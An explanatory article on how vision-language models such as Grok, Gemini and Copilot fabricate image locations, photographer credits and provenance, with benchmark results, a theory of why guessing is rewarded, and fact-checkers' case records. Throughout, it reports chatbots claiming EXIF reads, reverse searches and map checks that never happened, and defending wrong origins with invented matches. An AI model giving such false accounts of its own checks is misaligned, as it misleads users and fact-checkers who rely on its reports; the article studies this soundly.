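# How vision-language models invent locations and sources for images, and how far their stated confidence can be trusted

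## What it means for a model to invent a picture's location or source

A vision-language model is an AI model, such as Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT models or xAI's Grok, that takes images and text as input and answers in text. The chatbots that run on these models can usually search the web as well. Many people now upload news photographs to them and ask where the pictures come from. The replies tend to be specific, and they can be entirely wrong. One case from March 2026 concerns an aerial photograph of more than a hundred graves in Minab, southern Iran, for the victims of a strike on a girls' primary school. Satellite images confirm the location. According to Sky TG24's *Strage di bambine in Iran, l'AI non riconosce la foto delle tombe* (2026), which relays an experiment by the Guardian, Gemini's reply placed the graves in Kahramanmaraş, Turkey, after the 2023 earthquake, and claimed that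 this aerial view had become one of the most widely shared images of the disaster. Grok's reply placed them in a Jakarta cemetery in July 2021.

The provenance of an image is where it comes from: the place, the date, the photographer and the first publication. Geolocation is narrower. It means working out where the camera stood from what the picture shows, and vision-language models have become very good at it. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, tested 23 of them on 42 rounds from the world championship finals of GeoGuessr, a game in which players see a spot in Google Street View and mark it on a map. A guess that lands d kilometres from the true spot earns 5000·exp(−10d/D) points, where D is about 14,917 km for the world map, so a perfect guess earns 5000. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4352 points, which corresponds to an error of about 207 km. The better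 finalist in each round averaged 4770, or about 70 km. (The match was uneven: the finalists had one minute and a map, the models up to 40 steps for looking around and no map.)

Averages like these hide some very large errors. In *GeoAgent* (2026), a test in which models move through street imagery before they answer, half of Gemini 3.0 Flash's answers were within 5 km of the correct location, but others were so far off that its mean error was above 900 km. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, an article for the investigative group Bellingcat, which works largely from public sources, Postma and Ramalho (2026) checked Anthropic's claim that its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities" on outdoor photographs. They report big improvements but still regard humans as key.

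Along with a place, a model usually gives a justification, the visual clues and steps that support the answer. It may also give a stated confidence in that answer, either in words such as "likely" or as a number. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a well-calibrated model attaches "80%" to a hundred answers, about eighty of them are right. It therefore takes a long run of wrong answers at 95%, not just one, to show that a model is poorly calibrated.

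Abstention is declining to answer, or answering only at a coarser level such as the country. Some tests rule it out by requiring an answer and not allowing "unknown". *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. Its prompt required a complete response down to the exact location, although some models still failed to give one. Mao and colleagues permitted "I do not know" but scored it zero. On 80 locations that they had picked themselves, GPT-5.2 averaged 1243 points over all questions and 4324 over the ones it answered. Average scores can therefore make a model that often abstains look like one that cannot geolocate.

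In other tests, the model receives a claimed location and only has to judge whether it is correct. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *GeoContext*, give the example of a platform that wants to confirm a drop-off from a driver's photograph. A false acceptance occurs when the model answers "yes" but the claimed location is wrong.

### Four kinds of false answer

A model fabricates when it states a specific place, name, source or checking step as fact, without evidence, and the claim is false. Common usage is looser. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, a reprint of a Bellingcat test from 2025, uses "hallucination" for confident answers that name the wrong location. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), which compares models' reasons with those of expert GeoGuessr players, reserves the word for clues that the image does not contain. A model can make either error without the other,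 so it helps to distinguish a wrong guess offered as a guess, a wrong place stated as fact, an invented detail and an invented checking step.

A wrong guess offered as a guess is an ordinary error. Grainge and colleagues asked their 25 models for a "speculative guess", so a model that guessed wrong still did what the prompt asked. But their sample output names the Empire State Building and gives its coordinates to six decimal places. Someone who copies such an answer without the prompt passes on a guess as a statement of fact, so it makes sense to judge an answer together with its prompt.

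Answers that abstain only in part are harder to classify. In one example that Talreja and colleagues reproduce, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to name a city but identified the country as Germany, based on a white roadside post with an orange reflector. The road was in Czechia. A single label for the whole answer would miss either the abstention on the city or the wrong country stated as fact.

Whether a model has invented a location also depends on how precise a location the question asks for. Bellingcat's test included a photograph of a beach hotel in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most of the older models got the country right, but many then named Scheveningen, another Dutch seaside town, whose Ferris wheel stands on a pier. The wheel in the photograph is decent evidence for a seaside resort but no reason to choose Scheveningen, so a model that states the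 town as fact has invented it, even though the country is right. Zhang and Wang began their work after one of them photographed a building while travelling and a model named a more famous building a few hundred metres away. Tests that score distance barely penalise this kind of error. Most geolocation benchmarks cannot distinguish naming the building next door, an error of about 80 metres, from a perfect answer, but a traveller who wants to know what is in front of them has learned something false.

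Invented particulars are the names, dates and publications that a model makes up for a picture. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a test of seven chatbots by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. In that test, Microsoft's Copilot credited a photograph from an earthquake in Myanmar to "John Smith" and said he had taken it at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on 23 June 2025.

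Many cases are less clear-cut. Some of the sources that Gemini and Grok listed for the Minab photograph did not exist, and others were real but did not contain the picture. Citing a real article that never carried the picture still counts as invention, because the model made up the link between them. A May 2025 photograph of Pope Leo XIV at the Vatican is closer to a borderline case. Most of the chatbots the Tow Center tested got the place right but mistook the man for one of his predecessors and gave the wrong date and photographer. The date followed from a misreading of the picture, but nothing in the picture supported the photographer's name.

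A model invents a checking step when it reports a search, measurement or metadata reading that never took place. Copilot invented several in its report on the Myanmar photograph, claiming to have read the file's EXIF data (the record of time, camera and sometimes coordinates that a camera stores with a picture), run the image through three search engines and consulted the records of the US Copyright Office. The upload was a screenshot with no EXIF data, so Copilot could not have read any. In an experiment by Talreja and colleagues, models cited Google Maps, Street View and Google Earth even though they had no tools and could not have consulted them.

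When a chatbot does have tools, it is much harder to tell from the transcript alone whether it invented a search. GPT-5 called a real Reuters photograph from Gaza AI-generated and said that "a thorough reverse search" had found no copy in reputable outlets. GPT-5 did sometimes appear to run such searches, so it may have run one that failed, or it may not have searched at all. Only a log of the tool calls would show which happened.

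A model can also name the right place and give false reasons for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, again without tools, placed a street scene in a village near Zolotonosha, Ukraine, partly from blurry letters on a bus stop, and wrote that a search on Google Maps "confirms this exact location". The country was correct, so a test that scores countries would count the answer as a success, but a reader who trusted it because of the search would be relying on a check that never happened. Talreja and colleagues observe that weaker answers go straight to a conclusion and rationalise it in later steps, which would explain why a correct answer is such weak evidence that the stated reasons are true.

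### Four routes to an answer

Whether an answer could rest on evidence depends on how the system reached it. A photographer's name is rarely visible in the frame, so a model that uses only the picture usually can't find it. The methods below differ in what they can establish, even when they work well, and a chatbot may combine several in one reply.

| Route | Place | Date | Photographer | First publication |
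|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall from training | Yes, for a known landmark or a much-published picture | Only if the model learned this picture's caption | Only if the model learned this picture's credit | Rarely |
| Inference from clues | Region often, street sometimes | Roughly, from season, light or a recognisable event | No, unless a watermark or credit is visible | No |
| Search by description | Often, if the search finds the right event | Usually the date of the event | Only if a page found carries the same picture | Only if a page found carries the same picture |
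| Reverse image search | If a matching page gives it | At least a latest possible date | If a matching page credits it | The earliest copy in the index, which may not be the first |

In recall, a model matches what the picture shows to landmarks, or to the picture itself, in its training data. Recall fails when a landmark has copies or lookalikes elsewhere. In *HoloGeo*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show models misplacing a photograph from Las Vegas because of a structure like the Eiffel Tower, and one from Newport, in the United States, because of a Loch Ness Monster statue. To measure a landmark's influence, they mask it and compare the log-probability that the model gives to the place the landmark suggests, with and without the landmark visible. If the log-probability is much higher with the landmark visible, the landmark is driving the answer towards that place.

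It is hard to tell from outside whether a model recalled a correct answer or inferred it from clues. The GeoGuessr finals were broadcast publicly, so the models might have seen those rounds in training. Mao and colleagues therefore compared the models' scores on the finals with their scores on the 80 locations the team chose itself. The 23 models ranked almost identically on both sets, and 19 scored higher on the unbroadcast locations, which is evidence against memory of the finals as the explanation.

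Radu Casapu, who won the 2025 GeoGuessr World Cup, infers locations from clues. He told Georgia Tech that he starts with roads and electricity poles, which often stay the same throughout a country, and then turns to vegetation, landscape and architecture. Models can work in the same order. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 525 outdoor photographs without famous landmarks, metadata or other direct signs of location, and had models list the clues before reasoning from region to street. Gemini-3-Flash guessed within 25 km of the true location for 58% of the photographs and within 1 km for 26%.

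The researchers then edited a few small, distinctive details in each picture to suggest another place, and left the climate, terrain and general look alone. The share of guesses within 1 km of the true location fell to 4%. So the broad features of a scene mostly narrow the answer to a region, and identifying the street depends on a few small details. This matters for fabrication because a picture without those details may still support naming a country but not a street.

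Clues in a photograph can also indicate when it was taken. Zhang and Wang describe earlier work by Li and colleagues (2018), who inferred the sun's position from a single shadow and compared it with the position implied by the claimed time and coordinates. This method caught 91.5% of falsified photographs. It tests a claimed date and place but doesn't identify who took the photograph.

In a search by description, the system turns the picture into words and then searches the web for those words. Perplexity's chatbot found the right photographer this way for a picture of the Valencia floods of October 2024. It noted a Spanish number plate, stucco house fronts and muddy brown water, searched for the event, and then searched for photographers who had covered it. But one description fits many pictures. OpenAI's o4-mini-high mistook a kitchen in Morocco, wrecked by the earthquake of September 2023,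 for one in Kharkiv hit by Russian shelling, since both could be described as having a partly collapsed kitchen ceiling. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground*, point to the same weakness in geolocation, where a blurred shopfront brings up similar businesses in several cities and the model may settle on one without checking it against the picture. In such cases the search really happened and the page it found may be genuine, so the error looks better supported than a bare guess.

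Reverse image search tools such as Google's image search and TinEye search without words. They reduce a picture's colours, shapes and textures to a digital fingerprint and look for the same fingerprint among stored pictures. *GeoSearch* (Le-Duc, Nguyen-Son and Dao, 2026) builds this into a geolocation system. The system sends the photograph to Google Lens, passes text from the pages found to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and then tests whether the picture on the page matches. The test pairs up distinctive points in the two images and looks for a single geometric transformation that maps one set onto the other. The system accepts the match if it finds at least 50 pairs and at least half of them fit to within 4 pixels. If the match fails, the system keeps the search-based answer only when a separate similarity score is high enough, and otherwise uses an older method that does not search the web.

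On a standard set of 3,000 Flickr photographs, the full system placed 23.6% within 1 km of their true location, compared with 10.1% for GeoRanker, one of the older methods it can fall back on. These photographs are a favourable case because they come from a public sharing site, so copies are likely to be online. The matching test can also pass two different people's photographs of the same building if they were taken from similar positions. The match then supports the location, but the credit on the page belongs to someone else's picture.

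A photograph that a bystander posted minutes ago has no earlier copy to find, so the clues in the frame may be the only evidence available. With published news photographs, the limitation is more in how chatbots search. In the Tow Center's 2025 test, most chatbots searched by description even when a reverse image search would have found the original article. GPT-5 was a partial exception, as it sometimes returned addresses of pages that contained the picture.

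## Why a model answers when it cannot know: the theory

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a widely discussed paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace made-up answers to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text, and they prove that it will produce errors even if the text contains none. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant. The researchers argue that many errors survive this stage because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

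The proof does not depend on the kind of data. The paper mentions image inputs briefly, but all its examples are text. The claims below about places and photographers are therefore inferences from the theory.

### Why imitating correct text still produces errors

The argument compares generating statements with classifying them as valid or invalid. Any model that generates statements also works as a classifier, because it assigns each statement a probability. Let |E| be the number of plausible false statements and |V| the number of valid ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues test it on a mixture that is half valid statements, drawn from the training distribution, and half false ones picked at random. If it gets a fraction err_iiv of them wrong ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"), then the share of the model's own output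 that is false, err, satisfies

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures a weak form of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model puts above the cutoff and the total the training distribution puts there. The middle term is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for one right one.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing how much each mistake counts in the two tasks. A false statement above the cutoff makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the classification test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The classifier's other mistakes are valid statements below the cutoff. If δ is small, the model puts about as much total probability below the cutoff as the training distribution does. Valid statements there can account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability, since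 each gets no more than 1/|E|, so the rest goes to false statements.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model put too much probability above the cutoff, scaling that probability down would bring the model closer to the training text, which is what pretraining optimizes for. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it does not imitate the training text.

### Facts that follow no pattern

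Spelling follows rules, so a model can learn to spell words correctly from examples of other words. Many facts can't be inferred this way. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* came out, 1977, which a model can learn only through repetition.

Kalai and colleagues tie the error rate on facts of this kind to the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts that appear once matter because they give an estimate of how many facts never appeared at all, not because models forget them. Similarly, if 20 of the 100 birds on a list are the only one of their species, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the next bird belongs to a new species. The exact bound subtracts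 some corrections, but the one for sample size is only about 0.005 with a billion training examples. In simulations, Miao and Kearns (2026) varied how much of the training data was new, and the error rate changed as the theory predicts.

A photographer's credit is a fact without a pattern, since two people standing side by side can take nearly the same picture. A country is different, because the clues to it recur across thousands of training pictures and let a model place a street it has never seen. The theory therefore predicts more errors on credits than on places, and more on streets than on countries. Dates should fall somewhere in between, because a season leaves traces in a picture and a particular Tuesday usually doesn't. (The newsroom tests described later give a check on this order.)

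The prediction applies only when a model names someone. Many captions have no credit, and a model that imitates them will omit it, which the theory counts as a valid response. The prediction is also weaker for agency photographs, because dozens of outlets may print the same picture and credit. Invented book and article references pose a similar problem for the theory. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the April 2026 Nature version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues concede that other texts mention most publications many times, so facts that appear only once can't explain the invented references. They suggest that neural networks store such facts less reliably than databases do. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) attributes hallucination mainly to limited storage. By that explanation, a model could lose a photographer's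 name even if it had appeared often in training.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of naming the right photographer. If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a guess scores 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" always scores 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right would score higher on average than "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1−t) points for an error and stating this rule in the question. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The preprint prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3, as does the Nature version.) The same guess now scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, so not answering is better. A guess with a 75% chance of being right would break even.

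| Penalty for an error | Chance needed to break even (t) | Value of a guess with a 30% chance | With a 60% chance | With an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Most of the influential tests use the rule in the top row. Of ten that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Their results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how this affects rankings. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, despite making more than three times as many errors.

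Geolocation tests can have the same bias. Under the GeoGuessr formula, a pin 5,000 km from the true location scores about 175 points, so any pin scores higher than "I do not know", which Mao and colleagues scored as zero.

Human raters may add to the pressure to guess. Post-training often uses their judgements as the reward, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to evidence that they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because accuracy grading still favours naming a photographer when a chatbot searches for a photograph and finds nothing.

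In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the preprint, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". The Nature version adds an experiment from February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 when one point was deducted for each error. The other three models showed the same pattern. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject a method that reduces errors. But the team didn't train models under different scoring rules, so the experiment shows how the incentive could work but doesn't measure how much of today's guessing it caused.

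Stating the penalty in the question helps less than the calculation suggests. The four models did abstain more as the stated penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 they all still scored below a model that never answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open text models from the OLMo, Tulu and SmolLM families. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%, but then raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. *Good Memory Has ECC* reports a similar result for a vision-language model. In a 2026 test, InternVL3.5 30B answered nearly every question whether the penalty for an error was 1 point or 4.

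All of this is consistent with the idea that training favoured guessing, since a model can guess out of a habit formed in training without weighing points when it answers. But it also means that changing the instructions may not undo the habit.

### When prior knowledge overrides the picture

The theory so far applies equally to text-only models. A vision-language model usually also has an image encoder, which converts the picture into a series of vectors for the language model to process. This conversion may lose details such as a blurred shop sign. If the remaining information fits several places, the answer depends on the model's prior, meaning what its training makes likely before it processes the picture. The prior favours whatever appears most often in captions.

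Several models placed the Noordwijk beach hotel in Scheveningen. Suppose the Ferris wheel fits both towns equally well and training captions mention Scheveningen's wheel 20 times as often. The odds are then 20 to 1, and a model that follows them should be about 95% confident in Scheveningen. That would be a sensible estimate for a picture drawn at random from the training data, but people probably ask more often about pictures they can't place themselves, and these are less likely to show the famous location. Gemini's claim that the Minab graves were in Kahramanmaraş may have a similar origin, since a great many photographs of graves were published after the 2023 earthquake there.

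Lost detail may not be the main problem, however. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that masking the visual cues that trigger a model's prior raised accuracy on all five tasks for both models tested, and raised it more than masking random parts did. Masking adds no information, so the evidence for the right answer must already have been present in what the language model received. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from weaker evidence. Three models answered questions about pictures that defy common sense, with eight attempts at each question. The chance of at least one correct answer was 15 to 22 points higher than with a single attempt, but eight attempts would also help a model that was merely guessing.

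If a model retains a visual detail but still answers from its prior, a closer look at the image won't necessarily help. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) gave models tools that bring out visual evidence, but the tools did not reliably stop them from answering according to their priors.

Models also sometimes answer from the image instead of from what they already know. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), a model shown a rainbow-coloured bearskin hat answered "rainbow" instead of the usual "black", and the researchers traced this answer to the part of the image that shows the hat's colouring. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 recoloured objects. For a blue strawberry, for example, the model has to say both what colour this strawberry is and what colour strawberries usually are. The analysis keeps only the cases in which the model gets both answers right, which shows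 that it has both pieces of information.

These experiments used objects, colours and counts, so applying their results to places is another inference. The geolocation results in the previous section are mixed. The replica Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas outweighed the rest of the scene, but the small edits by Shi and colleagues could mislead models only because the models were using fine detail.

### Objections to the theory

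Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account altogether. A transformer, the architecture behind these models, always has to produce the next token. They argue that it represents which words occur together and has no internal state for not knowing something. Where training data is thin, it produces whatever keeps the text coherent. If so, better scoring could change the style of its answers but couldn't give it grounds for deciding when to abstain. They therefore want an external system that checks each claim and blocks the ones it can't validate.

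The preprint already contained a reply to the general claim that such errors are inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database, and outputs "I don't know" when it finds none, never makes anything up, so the errors are inevitable only for models that stay calibrated to their training text. This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a database is the sort of external check that Ackermann and Emanuilov recommend.

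The SimpleQA results are a better answer. GPT-5-mini got 21.8% of the questions right when told always to guess. Without that instruction, it answered about 37% of them and got 16.0% of the full set right, compared with the roughly 8% expected if it had chosen which to answer at random. It therefore abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong, which is hard to explain if it has no usable signal of its own uncertainty. The signal is far from perfect, since more than half of the answers it did give were wrong. The experiments on abstention address whether vision-language models have a comparable signal for places and credits.

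Another criticism, made in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), is that Kalai and colleagues blame both missing knowledge and the reward for answering, but never vary one while holding the other fixed. A wrong photo credit could also come from either cause. The model may never have learned the photographer's name, or it may have had good reason to doubt the name it gave and answered anyway.

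The theory is also hard to test on commercial models. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the theory's two main quantities, the probability of unseen facts and the degree of miscalibration, can be estimated only indirectly. For photographs, an outsider would need to know how many credits appear exactly once in a company's training data. Without that number, the theory can predict that a model will get credits wrong more often than countries, but not how often.

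### Invented justifications

The theory does least to explain why models invent reasons to support their answers. It counts a whole reply as one error if any part of it is false. Gemini's reply about the Minab graves would be one error with or without the added claim that the picture had become famous. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it would be natural to count degrees of error in longer replies, but their framework doesn't do so. The scoring argument does no more to explain the invented reasons, because a test that marks only the final answer gives the same score whether or not the model includes them.

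Human raters may partly explain the invented checks, since an answer that describes a search probably looks more convincing to someone who can't verify it. Automated graders may have a similar weakness. The Nature version notes that language models used as judges sometimes mark long incorrect answers as correct. Ackermann and Emanuilov would point to coherence. Articles that identify a photograph's source usually describe how the writer found it, so a model continuing text in this style will describe a check whether or not it made one. This fits Copilot's report on the Myanmar photograph, but it is a conjecture and doesn't predict which replies will contain an invented check.

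Grading for accuracy might even reinforce the habit. In the reply that placed a Ukrainian street scene near Zolotonosha, the country was right but the Google Maps search was invented. If training rewards such a reply for the correct country, it makes the model more likely to write all parts of such a reply, including the false claim of a search.

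## Invented origins recorded by fact-checkers

People often ask chatbots about a picture within hours of an event, before anyone has fact-checked it. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) reports that during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025, social media users turned to a chatbot for verification and encountered more falsehoods. Fact-checkers have since recorded many such false replies. The most useful records also establish where the picture really came from, as two from March 2026 do in detail.

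### The Glasgow fire

In March 2026 a fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. Someone posted a video of it on X with a caption placing the scene in Tel Aviv, days after Israel and the United States had attacked Iran. When a user asked Grok about the video, its public reply described firefighters at a major blaze in a Tel Aviv building. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact matched the clip to a video that Vyro Media had posted and the BBC had also used (*Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv*, 2026).

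Grok may have just repeated the caption. That explanation fits ChatGPT less well. When Full Fact (2026) asked it about the fire in a separate trial, it named N12, an Israeli news outlet, and gave a posting date and a street. ChatGPT may have found a genuine N12 report on another fire through a web search and taken the details from there. In that case, it invented the link between the report and this picture.

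Details like these make an answer look as if someone has checked it. They also make it easier to disprove than a bare "Tel Aviv", since a reader could go through N12's posts for that day or compare the street with the video. But the people most likely to be misled are those who asked a chatbot to avoid this work.

Grok also made the opposite mistake about the same fire. When another user asked whether a photograph of the scene was real, Grok repeatedly said it was AI-generated. Full Fact geolocated the photograph to a street near the station and matched its details to other pictures of the fire. Grok later apologised and accepted that it had misidentified the video, but the apology Full Fact reports does not cover the photograph.

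### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, an account called Globe Eye News posted a video on X and wrote that US and Israeli strikes had hit a girls' school in Iran. The school was in Minab, and Gemini and Grok later placed its victims' graves in Turkey and Indonesia. A user asked Grok for the precise time and location of the video. Chandra (2026) followed the replies over about a day in *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM.

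Grok's first reply placed the video at the Army Public School in Peshawar, Pakistan, where the Taliban killed more than 140 people on 16 December 2014. It added that the scene matched verified footage from the BBC, NBC and CNN. When another user asked for proof, Grok linked to a 2014 NBC broadcast about the Peshawar attack, but the footage in the broadcast looked nothing like the video.

After a user pointed this out, Grok replied that the video was identical to footage of the Peshawar attack and listed the crowds, the damaged building, the smoke, the debris and a silver car as exact matches. Most of these details don't help identify the location. Crowds, smoke and debris appear in footage of almost any attack on a building, and if they appear in 95% of videos from both Peshawar and Minab, seeing them doesn't change the odds between the two places. The silver car could have been useful evidence,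 but only if it also appeared in footage known to come from Peshawar, and the NBC report did not contain the scene.

In the same reply, Grok claimed that the link had failed as proof because the clip was amateur footage of the event, often reused by hoaxers, while the links had only been to news coverage. This meant the claim could no longer be tested by the check Grok itself had offered, because the clip no longer had to appear in any news report. Grok also denied that any US or Israeli strike on an Iranian school had taken place.

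On the same day, Grok told other users that the video instead came from Kabul and showed the May 2021 attack on the Sayed Al-Shuhada school, in which the Islamic State's Afghan branch killed dozens of girls. It repeated this several times, but later told some users that the pictures did come from Minab, that they matched the day's bombing "100%", and that the images from Kabul looked different.

Investigative reporter Nilo Tabrizy had already correctly geolocated the building to Minab and posted its coordinates on 28 February. The BBC also verified clips of the explosion.

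When users accused Grok of lying, it replied that it was "just updating on verification". News reports from Minab, Iran, were still coming in, and a careful person might also have changed their mind. But those reports can't explain why Grok gave some users Peshawar as the origin and others Kabul. They also don't excuse its earlier certainty, since it presented all three origins as verified when at most one could be right.

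Within about ten days, Grok accepted a false caption on the Glasgow video and rejected a true one on the Minab video. A general tendency to believe or to doubt captions would explain only one of these errors.

### Older events in place of new ones

Peshawar and Kabul were both sites of earlier attacks on schools. Several shorter reports describe similar substitutions. AFP reported in August 2025 that Grok had attributed a photograph of a starving girl in Gaza to Yemen. Ground News' *X's AI Chatbot Claims Carney Isn't PM, Russian Video Set in Toronto* describes a November 2025 case in which Grok placed a Russian hospital video in Canada. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* covers footage of a crowd on the US channel MSNBC, and Full Fact mentions a video of the "Unite the Kingdom" rally in Britain.

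| Picture | Real origin | Origin in the reply | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the attacked school | Minab, 2026 | Peshawar, 2014; Kabul, 2021 | Grok |
| Aerial photograph of graves | Minab, 2026 | Kahramanmaraş, 2023 | Gemini |
| The same photograph | Minab, 2026 | Jakarta, 2021 | Grok |
| Photograph of a starving girl | Gaza | Yemen | Grok |
| Hospital video | Russia, 2021 | Toronto, 2020 | Grok |
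| MSNBC footage of a crowd | 2025 | Women's March, 2017 | Grok |
| Video of the "Unite the Kingdom" rally | 2025 | 2020 | Grok |

In every row that has dates, the reply dated the picture between one and twelve years too early. The theory in the previous section predicts this for breaking news. A model's training data can't contain captions for an event that happened yesterday, so its prior can only favour events already in that data. Search by description could also produce these errors.

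A third possibility is that the models imitate fact-checks. Articles that debunk viral videos very often conclude that the footage is old and was filmed somewhere else. Grok's replies about Minab followed the same formula, and one called the clip a recycled hoax. If models have learned this formula, they might apply it to genuine new footage. This is a conjecture, and the recorded cases fit all three explanations.

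Commenting on the Toronto case, researcher Vered Shwartz told the Canadian news site rdnewsnow that language models sometimes "mix and match facts" into fluent and authoritative text. She said Grok can connect a video with a description without any training in fact-checking. Her account fits the Toronto reply, which combined a real video with a real but unrelated case, but it doesn't explain why the unrelated case is so often an older one.

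Sometimes an image contains enough detail to show that it has been given the wrong origin. The event in the MSNBC footage took place at the same location as the 2017 Women's March, so the general scene suggested the wrong year, and recognising the place would not have distinguished the two events. But That's Nonsense points out that the trees had a different amount of foliage, which pointed to the right year.

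### Errors about whether a picture is real

Many of the errors that fact-checkers record are about whether a picture is genuine, and these need separate treatment. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025), an AFP report, describes an image that appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. In answers to users, Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of its search, identified the image as authentic. AFP traced it to a web developer who had made it "for fun" with Nano Banana, Google's own image generator. Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot also identified a Gemini-generated picture of a torchlit protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir as genuine.

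In the Co case, the false location was supplied with the image and Google's tool only endorsed it, which is close to a false acceptance. A model that says an image from Minab shows Peshawar has invented a false location. A single reply can also endorse one false location and invent another, and one study counted how often this happened.

*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, examined Grok's replies about an AI-generated video that supposedly showed damage to Tel Aviv's airport. Before users' corrections appeared under the post, 31% of the replies repeated the caption's claim that the video showed damage at that airport. Roughly another 3% confirmed the damage but named a different airport from the one in the caption, bringing the share that accepted the fake as real to 34%.

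The two kinds of error also need different checks. If a reverse image search finds an earlier copy of a video from another city, the caption is wrong. A newly generated image may have no earlier copy, so finding none doesn't show whether the image is generated or a new photograph. Alon Yamin of Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, told AFP that chatbots lack the specialised visual understanding needed to recognise such images. He has a commercial interest in that view, but AFP's examples are consistent with it.

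Making chatbots more suspicious of images would not solve the problem, because they would make more errors like the one about the Glasgow photograph. After the Minab strike, a real photograph of the children's graves circulated, and Full Fact's trial included a fake image of a funeral for Iranian children. A chatbot that accepted or dismissed all such pictures would be wrong about one of these.

### Changing answers and corrections

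Grok's replies about the school show that the same chatbot can give different people different origins for the same video. Google Lens, which shows an AI-written overview alongside its image matches, had a similar problem. For *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (August 2025), the charity Full Fact used Google Lens to search screenshots from misleading videos it had already debunked. For at least ten clips, the overview failed to recognise inauthentic content or made other false claims. Its text also changed between searches of the same image.

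This result matters because Google Lens does search by the picture itself. In four of the examples, the overview repeated the false claim that had spread with the clip on social media. One likely reason is that a search for copies of a viral video mostly finds the posts that made it viral, along with their captions. Even after finding the right picture, the system still has to determine which of the pages that carry it are reliable.

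Asking a model the same question twice is a simple way to detect some of these errors. In an experiment by Kalai and colleagues, a system declined to answer whenever two of its attempts disagreed. Such a system would have declined to locate the school video if it had answered Peshawar once and Kabul once. It would have missed the error if it had answered Kabul both times, and Grok gave that answer to several people.

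Ground News reported that Grok corrected itself in the Toronto case after users challenged it. In the Peshawar exchange, however, a well-founded objection led to a longer defence of the wrong answer. Even when a correction is made, someone who read an earlier reply in another conversation may never learn of it.

The clearest change in Grok's replies came after X users added a community note, a short correction that appears under a post, to the fake airport video. DFRLab found that the earliest screenshot of the note dates from 2:39 p.m. and that Grok had begun to cite it by 2:40 p.m. The short gap suggests that Grok changed its answer because it had found the note, not because it had analyzed the video again.

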